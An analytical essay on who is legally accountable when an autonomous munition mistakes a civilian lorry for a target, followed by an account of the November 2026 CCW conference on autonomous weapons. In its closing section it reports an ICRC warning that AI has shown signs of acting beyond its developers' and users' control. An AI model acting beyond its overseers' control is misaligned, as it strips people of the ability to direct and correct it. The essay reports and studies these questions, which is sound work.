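Suppose the commander has read in a test report that the munition mistakes one in twenty lorries with long loads for a rocket launcher. If the munition examines ten such lorries before it finds a real launcher, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 40 percent. Launching would be reckless unless there was a very strong military reason, but the commander would not know that a civilian lorry would be hit. A court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt could convict, while the International Criminal Court might have to acquit.

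If the commander also widens the search area to take in a main road, the chance that the munition will attack civilians rises to 87 percent with 40 pipe lorries in the area, and to over 99 percent with 100. At some point a commander who knows these figures is practically certain of such an attack, and most lawyers would then accept that the commander intended it. The Statute does not define that point, but widening the search area can take a commander past it even if the weapon is the same.

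Similarly, a commander who ignores a warning from an intelligence officer that farmers are moving pipes that day, and that the software confuses pipes with launchers, can no longer claim an honest mistake. Ignoring the warning would probably violate the duty to take precautions. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a prosecutor can use the failure as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

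If the commander should have known about the pipes but didn't, neither treaty makes the attack a war crime. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others could use ordinary criminal law or military discipline. Bo and colleagues warn that negligence may still be hard to prove, because over-trust in automation and opaque software can prevent users from noticing a risk.

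### Why command responsibility fits a machine badly

Command responsibility has a lower mental threshold, so it might seem to close this gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for prosecution.

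Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, identifies four obstacles to applying this rule to an autonomous weapon. The most basic is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, which a munition cannot do because it has no guilty mind. Second, the commander may have had no reason to expect the particular attack. Third, the commander may be unable to stop the munition, especially once the link has failed, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Fourth, a commander who cannot stop the munition may not have effective control over it.

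The first obstacle is decisive, but it also applies to attacks by humans. A pilot who honestly mistook the lorry for a rocket launcher would have committed no war crime, so the pilot's commander could not be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent one.

In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako argues that command responsibility "fails" when applied to these weapons, but later calls it a key accountability mechanism. Mako writes that under this doctrine, a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects could be liable for a war crime. This seems to combine command responsibility with liability for one's own crime. The commander in the example launched a weapon they knew or should have known was defective. A court would have to judge that as the commander's own crime, so the higher mental threshold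 of Article 30 would apply. The court could apply the lower threshold of Article 28 only by treating the weapon as a subordinate, and the expert group's 2019 principles warned states against treating such weapons like people.

Article 28 still covers a commander's responsibility for the people who use the weapon. If a commander learns that an operator has been drawing search areas over villages to kill civilians, the commander must stop the operator and report the crime.

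Human Rights Watch also asks whether one munition's mistake would put a commander on notice about that munition only, or about every munition with the same software. It should count as a warning about all identical copies, because they share the fault. But somebody has to tell the other commanders. Until then, each can launch the same munition over the same kind of farmland and truthfully claim not to have known.

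### The officials who approved the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must therefore consider where and how the army intends to use the weapon, as well as what it is. They might approve it for open desert but not for towns, or only against tanks. The army can put such limits into the manual, and a commander who departs from them will find it harder to plead ignorance.

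Reviewers can state fairly simply what sets off the Israeli Harpy, which Grünwald and Kehl describe as a munition that searches a defined area for radar signals and dives onto their source. A munition that recognises shapes is harder to review, because reviewers have to ask which civilian objects look like its targets, and there is no complete list of those. In this case, the reviewers approved such a munition without testing it on pipe lorries. Whether that was careless depends partly on how common those lorries are where the army expected to fight.

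There is no agreed review procedure to judge the reviewers against. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 percent of the time is indiscriminate, and find no general answer in the law. Suppose engineers had updated the software after the review, a month before the strike, so that it would find more launchers, and the update also made it more likely to mistake pipes for rockets. There is some agreement that a change affecting compliance with the law requires a new review, but none on how to recognise such a change.

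A state that skipped the review or carried it out badly breached Article 36 if it is a party to the Protocol, which the United States, for example, is not. The individual reviewers would rarely be criminals. One of them might delete the results about pipes to get the munition into service on time, but a charge of assisting a war crime requires that somebody committed one. The Rome Statute also requires that the person assisted *for the purpose* of making the crime easier, and this reviewer's purpose was to meet a deadline. National law might punish the deletion as fraud, a breach of duty or perhaps negligent killing.

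Outsiders might never learn of the deletion, because states do not have to publish their reviews.

### The developer

The engineers are even further from the attack. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and they may have finished the software years before this war began. Many people contributed to the software, so each can blame somebody else's code, the choice of training images or the army's use of the munition. An engineer who deliberately built it to attack civilians could face prosecution, but merely failing to think of irrigation pipes could not make an engineer guilty of a war crime.

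The families might sue the company for damages, since a civil lawsuit does not require criminal intent. Human Rights Watch explains why this would probably fail even in the United States, whose courts are unusually open to claimants. A military contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company disclosed any danger that it knew about and the government did not. The company would lose this protection if it had concealed the problem with pipes. But American courts have also granted contractors immunity for harm in combat, which might still block the claim.

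Without immunity, the families would have to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch argues that a civilian death does not prove one, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. That argument is weaker here, because the munition selected the lorry as its target. The company could reply that it had promised an error rate of one in 1,000 and that this attack fell within that rate. To rebut this, the families would need the test data, which the government would probably keep secret.

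### Why the state can be liable when nobody is guilty

A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Mako, in a Lieber Institute article, suggests that attribution becomes difficult when an autonomous system behaves unpredictably without specific human direction. Attribution looks straightforward in the lorry case because the soldiers who launched the munition are organs of the state. The state would remain responsible even if they had exceeded their orders. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility.

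The company is a private actor, so its mistakes are not automatically attributable to the state. They are attributable if the company acted on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control. Otherwise, the state answers for what its own officials did, such as accepting the munition without an adequate review.

Deciding whether the state broke a rule is harder. The general law of state responsibility does not require fault, but a particular rule may. Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some lawyers interpret this to cover only deliberate attacks, in which case hitting the lorry by mistake did not violate it. Others think an attack can violate the related ban on indiscriminate attacks even if nobody meant to harm civilians.

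Governments also disagree. In working papers for the expert group, the United States wrote that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such", while Switzerland wrote that states remain legally responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. The two positions are closer than they appear because the Swiss statement also refers to unlawful acts, and neither statement specifies which malfunctions are unlawful.

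The duty to take feasible precautions is the most promising legal basis for accountability. It concerns how much care the state's agents took, so a court could find a breach without finding that anyone intended to kill farmers. A common test is whether a reasonable commander, with the information reasonably available, would have done the same.

This also explains how a state can be liable when no person is guilty. Suppose a tester wrote an annex about the confusion over pipes, the manual's writer left it out, and the commander never heard of the problem. The tester did the job properly, the writer was careless at worst, and the commander relied on an approved manual. None of them committed a war crime. But the state had the information and sent out the weapon without telling the commander, which could well amount to a failure to take feasible precautions.

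Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats state and individual responsibility as complementary. Compensating the victims' families would not replace punishing an officer who had ignored a warning, or vice versa.

A responsible state must stop the violation if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation for the injury. For four deaths, this mainly means money, though the army should also withdraw the munition from farmland or correct the software. The victims' state can demand all this on behalf of its citizens, but the families depend on it to do so, and it may prefer to drop the claim in a peace settlement.

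The families could sue the attacking state themselves, but state immunity would probably block the claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for serious violations of the law of war. The United States government is immune in its own courts from claims over policy choices, combat and events abroad, and any of these could apply to the lorry case. When relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States, the court dismissed the case because the shootdown was a combat activity. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

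If every precaution was adequate and the lorry was the one in 1,000, the state may have broken no rule. If so, it owes the families nothing under the law of war, though it may choose to pay.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the mistakes of people

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The organisation had given the US military the hospital's coordinates. The military's investigators found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized, and that some personnel had violated the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, explaining that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

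An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is even closer to the lorry case. Analysts watched a white car for about eight hours and concluded that it was carrying explosives for an attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry found errors but no violation of the law of war, and nobody was punished.

People selected both targets, so autonomy cannot have created the gap. It arose because the law of war crimes largely excludes honest mistakes, even terrible ones. In the lorry case, the munition made an error, and a soldier who made the same error in good faith would not have committed a war crime either. Human Rights Watch's comparison therefore doesn't fit this case, because it contrasts the autonomous weapon with a soldier who commits a crime and can stand trial even if the commander knew nothing.

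Autonomy could still widen the gap. At Kunduz, investigators could question the people who had chosen the building, and the military could discipline them for what they had missed. In the lorry case, nobody can be faulted for missing the pipes, because no person looked at the lorry. The commander relied on the reviewers and the reviewers on the tests, as large organisations have to. The more decisions an army makes before an attack rather than during it, the more often everyone involved will have acted reasonably on what they knew.

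A human attacker may also realize that the target is unlawful and fire anyway, a crime that prosecutors can try to prove. There is never such a defendant when a munition makes the decision. That is no loss if it means fewer deliberate killings, but it is a loss if an army blames the munition's errors for killings that it wanted.

Autonomy might make prosecution easier in one respect. A test report signed by the commander is good evidence of what the commander knew before launch, whereas it is hard to prove what a pilot believed at night under fire.

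### Paying, recording and naming

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a category of "war torts", modelled on the civil law that makes people pay for accidents. Under Crootof's 2016 proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of the law of war caused by autonomous weapons, even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians in war, whatever the weapon.

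In the lorry case, the families would still have to show a serious violation under the earlier version, which is the most disputed part of their claim. Under the later version, they would need to prove only that the munition killed their relatives. Families of people killed by a careful artillery strike would also be entitled to payment, which seems right, since their loss is the same.

War torts would also correct a weakness of judging one launch at a time. If each launch has a 1 percent chance of killing civilians by mistake, an army that launches 500 munitions is over 99 percent certain to do so at least once, even if no commander is reckless. The defence ministry can predict this and would have to budget for compensation, which would give it a reason to buy a more reliable munition.

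Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither punishes the guilty nor shows that justice has been done. This is a good reason not to let payment replace prosecution, but it is a weak argument against paying when nobody is guilty. Small payments may also deter little, particularly if a rich state can treat them as a cost of fighting. The main obstacle is political, because states would have to waive their immunity or set up a body to hear claims, and those that oppose binding rules on the weapons are unlikely to do either.

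A duty to keep records and investigate would be less demanding for them. Mako wants weapons to log their decisions, and Bo and colleagues think digital logs and audits might help trace an unlawful attack to the people involved. In the lorry case, the explosion destroyed the log, but the army can still preserve the software version, the test results, the commander's limits and whatever the munition transmitted before the jamming.

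The duty would have to apply to every strike that may have hit civilians. States must already investigate suspected grave breaches, the most serious violations of the Geneva Conventions and Protocol I. But an officer who assumes that the software failed through no one's fault may see no crime to investigate, and then nobody finds the missing annex. Families and courts would also need access to the results. Mako proposes mandatory legal reviews and an international body to monitor compliance. The body could help if it were allowed to see classified tests.

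Naming a responsible commander for each launch would not change Article 30, so a named commander who did not know about the pipes would still not be guilty of a war crime. But a state could make it an offence under its own law for that commander to launch without reading the test results, or outside the approved conditions, whether or not anyone died. After the lorry strike, the army would have to warn every named commander about irrigation pipes. Any of them who then sent the same munition over the same fields could no longer claim that another driver's death was an unforeseeable accident.

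## What governments argued and decided in November 2026

Only an agreement between states can require an enemy's commander to read the test results, because national law binds only a state's own commanders. When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, governments had two rival plans for reaching such an agreement. On 4 November the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument. On 13 November Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes both proposals and the decision that followed.

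### Five days without an agenda

The first dispute was about who could speak. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. The observers include the European Union, which is not a party to the CCW. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session.

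The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, could not open formal business without an agenda. Delegates therefore met informally to get around the veto, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc summarises, and Russia kept the observers out. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the treaty was working. The final document does not name the states that objected. The main accounts of the discussions come from diplomats who spoke to reporters and from Løvold, whose publisher wants a new treaty.

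On Tuesday Pakistan told the conference that it faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states also backed the one-year deadline. Løvold reports that by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that not everyone has accepted. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

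On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

During the night the treaty's supporters gave way in stages. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone. Negotiators announced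 the result at 4:30 a.m. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had feared leaving with nothing.

If Løvold's account is right, Russia objected to more than binding law. It refused to let the two o'clock draft mention prohibitions, even though that draft left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

### What "elaborate by consensus" means

The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding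 protocol.

The verb in a mandate matters less than whether the mandate calls for a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the expert group has to write rules before its members know whether the rules will bind them. A government that might accept a strict limit on search areas as advice may refuse the same limit as law, so it has a reason to keep the wording weak until the end.

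The group will carry forward the elements it agreed in September, which the conference formally endorsed. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will describe the group's progress to the annual meeting of the parties from 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. The parties also approved one new full-time post in the treaty's support unit. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700.

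日本時事新聞 compares the decision with the three main proposals:

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
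| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The adopted decision combines the second plan's deadline with the American plan's meeting time. This gives the group 20 days over two years to write the instrument. The seven states wanted 25 days in 2027 alone. The group took about 30 days over three years to agree on the elements.

To produce a binding protocol on this timetable, the group must agree on a text and on recommending it as a protocol, and the parties must then agree to adopt it. A single government can object at each step. If adopted, the protocol would bind only the states that joined it. As of May 2026, 111 of the 128 parties to the CCW had joined its ban on blinding lasers, which is over 30 years old and not very controversial.

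### Two disagreements

Governments disagree about how much control people must keep over an attack, and about whether an international rule should be binding. Reports of the conference mostly sorted governments by their position on a binding rule, which gives a different order from sorting them by how much human control they think is necessary.

In September, China resisted the proposed control measures more than the United States did. But when a General Assembly committee voted in October on a call to start negotiations, China abstained and the United States voted against it. The United States accepts some of the control measures as always necessary, but does not want a treaty to require them.

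Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. In September, however, Britain had argued for the broader definition of the weapons. It seems more worried about what a text would oblige it to do than about which weapons the text covers.

France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. This could work if the binding part contained a few bans and the rest explained how armies should keep control. States may find it easier to accept a firm ban on unpredictable weapons than a fixed time limit on every search. Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, although it has wanted a binding protocol in the past. According to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), the EU asked for an "ambitious negotiating mandate"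 but left the legal form open.

The seven states wanted to settle the remaining questions during negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland and Pakistan had also defended the stricter wording in September.

Russia wants to leave the form of human control to each state. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictions or bans. Israel objects more specifically that the law of war does not require a separate human determination for each use of a weapon.

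India's position is harder to determine. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and members of that group submitted a paper urging a binding instrument. But a group's paper is weak evidence of what each member will accept in talks where it has a veto. SIPRI names India and Cuba as the main objectors to a draft report in 2021, when their objections forced the expert group's chair to issue it as a personal summary.

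The two disagreements also affect each other. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian representatives removed safeguards from the non-binding September text. That governments fought over this text suggests they thought even non-binding wording had some effect, and they may also have expected the wording to become a treaty later.

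### Does existing law suffice?

The resisting governments mainly argue that the law of war already covers these weapons. The United States told the UN in 2024 that this law applies to the use of any weapon system. In its paper of 4 November 2026, it added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

This is a reasonable challenge. Someone who wants a new rule should be able to describe an attack that is wrong but currently legal, and many of the usual examples don't qualify. For example, a commander who releases a munition over a crowded market, expecting it to hit shoppers, already breaks the law. A treaty that only repeated the ban on such attacks would add nothing. A treaty that went further would sometimes forbid a lawful attack, which might leave the commander with a more destructive way to hit the same target.

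But the law is unclear on the questions that autonomy raises. The ICRC reads it as requiring a commander to judge every possible strike before launch, while the Bundestag researchers read it as leaving the human role open. Two armies could follow these different readings in good faith, and one would release a munition over farmland where the other would not. The American plan supports this reply, because governments would not need years to write an instrument on how the law applies if they already agreed about it.

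Uncertainty remained after the September elements. In a working paper for the conference, the ICRC wrote that the expert group had confirmed general principles of the law of war but had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. The final text omitted a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite wide support for one.

States need to clarify the law. They could do this without a treaty, but a government cannot drop a treaty as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A state that leaves the CCW or one of its protocols stays bound for another year and, if it is then at war, until the war ends. This matters because a country will be under the most pressure to release a munition that nobody can recall when it is losing a war.

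### Is it too early?

Governments have struggled for a decade to define autonomous weapons. The United States said in its 2024 submission that disagreement about which weapons were under discussion had led governments to want different outcomes. Governments need to know which weapons a treaty covers before they can judge what they would be giving up. But if drafters fix the definition too early, it may cover missile defences that governments want to keep, or miss weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

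This argument was stronger before September. The expert group has now adopted a definition by consensus, with American and Russian agreement, and the conference has endorsed it. The definition is still unclear in places, such as what counts as a "specific group of targets", and wording that is good enough for a report may be too loose for a treaty that states can accuse each other of breaking. But negotiators usually settle such drafting questions during negotiations. The claim that negotiations are "premature" is also hard to test unless the government making it says what would make the time right. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted the State Department's view that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating, because states still had basic disagreements. Three years later Zakharova made much the same argument for Russia.

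The American paper makes a better argument about time. States can revise a non-binding instrument as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Both advantages are real, but the second is small on the schedule the United States proposed. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force two years and nine months after states adopted it. At that pace, the protocol the seven states wanted, if adopted in November 2027, would have been in force by August 2030, about eight months after the first version of the American instrument. Negotiators might have missed the 2027 deadline, though. Under its previous mandate, the expert group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025, as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records, and it needed until September 2026.

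### Could autonomy protect civilians?

The resisting states also claim that autonomy can reduce harm. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, says that one of the main humanitarian challenges is working out how to *use* these technologies for humanitarian ends. It cites one of the group's own guiding principles, which recognises that the technologies can help armies comply with the law of war. The November paper repeats that autonomous functions, properly used, can lower the risk to civilians. According to Breaking Defense, Washington feared that a treaty would hold back life-saving uses in countries that obeyed it.

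Suppose an army wants to destroy a howitzer on the edge of a village where jamming has cut every data link. It could fire forty unguided shells, several of which would probably land among the houses, or send one munition that searches a single field, recognises the howitzer and dives onto it. If the munition works as designed, the village would be much safer than under shelling. A rule requiring someone to approve the target over a live link would prohibit using the munition here but still allow the shelling.

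The example is persuasive because the alternative is so bad. When the link holds, an officer can select the howitzer on a screen and let the software steer the weapon with the same accuracy. The software can also abort the attack if a bus appears. Neither function requires the machine to choose the target, and the September definition excludes weapons whose specific target people have chosen. Much of the benefit that governments claim for autonomy therefore comes from precise guidance and automatic aborts, which a treaty on autonomous weapons need not restrict.

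The American argument is strongest on battlefields where communications are jammed, but it is an argument against a rule requiring constant communication, which the ICRC does not propose. The munition searching one field for a howitzer might satisfy most of the ICRC's restrictions. It would fail the requirement that no civilians or civilian objects be present, which is a good reason to negotiate over that requirement but does not show that every binding rule would lead to more deaths.

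Breaking Defense reports another American worry, that a treaty would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. A protocol on autonomous weapons would indeed not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender. The United States has preferred a non-binding political declaration that covers all military uses of AI, but a government can support both the declaration and a protocol.

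### Who would be bound?

For a country with dangerous neighbours, the most serious objection to a protocol may be that it binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 sets out this objection for Japan, whose government asked in 2024 for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. North Korea, Russia and Japan's ally the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol and these four states did not, it would accept limits while the weapons around it stayed unregulated. Ukraine would face the same problem more urgently, since it is already fighting Russia and both sides jam each other's drones.

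A non-binding text does not solve this problem, though. A careful government would follow it even when a careless one did not, so its army would face the same disadvantage. The objection favours a non-binding text only if Japan or Ukraine expects to depart from it when necessary. Wanting that freedom may be sensible, but the text would then protect nobody in the cases that matter most. The objection is a clearer reason to keep the talks in a forum where Russia, China and the United States take part, as Japan has asked, even though each of them would have a veto.

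### 98 states and 163 votes

Two numbers circulated widely as measures of support for a treaty. The first, 98 states, is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a news item published halfway through the conference. Other counts are close to it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report of nearly 100 countries, and the Guardian reported more than 100.

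On 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted in New York on a resolution that called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 in favour, five against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstentions. Counting abstentions, 92 percent voted in favour.

The figures of 163 and 98, three weeks apart, are not comparable because they cover different groups of states and different questions. All UN members can vote in the committee, and at least 35 of the 163 must be outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. The resolution asked for negotiations on an instrument, so a government that wanted a non-binding one could vote for it, while the campaign's count concerns a *legally binding* instrument. Of the six governments that diplomats described as resisting binding rules alongside Russia,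 the United States and Israel voted against the resolution, but Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not.

The New York resolution also obliges no government to act, so voting for it is a weaker commitment than supporting a mandate in Geneva, which would require a government to send negotiators and perhaps accept the result. The count of 98 states is therefore probably the better measure of support for a treaty, though the campaign group that compiled it had a reason to count generously. Neither number could decide the outcome in Geneva, because a single objection could block a mandate even if all 98 states were parties to the CCW and so made up 77 percent of its membership.

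### Collapse or advance?

The ICRC regretted the outcome the same day and renewed its call for a treaty, warning that AI had shown signs of acting beyond the control of its developers and users. It also described the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". His colleague Anna Hehir told NPR that the weapons were likely to spread in the meantime, because individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some of them.

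Officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she conceded the glass was "half full or half empty". The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward". A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly assessing its own work.

The headlines disagreed just as much. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) drew on a Guardian report that the talks collapsed just before 5 a.m. after Russian objections. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) carried a Reuters story about the same decision.

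In their headlines, The Guardian compared the outcome with the mandate for a binding treaty that most delegations wanted on Monday, which did fail, while Reuters reported what governments had agreed to do next. The expert group's mandate was due to run out at the end of 2026, so without a decision there would have been no formal talks in 2027. The group has also moved from listing elements under its old mandate to writing an instrument.

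Both headlines can mislead. The talks ended with an agreed timetable, so they did not collapse, as the Guardian's own account of the weaker mandate makes clear. The 2028 deadline is for the expert group's report, not for regulation, and the group could meet it by recommending a non-binding text. The Associated Press came closest, reporting in its headline that nations agreed to more talks "but no firm commitment to rein them in".
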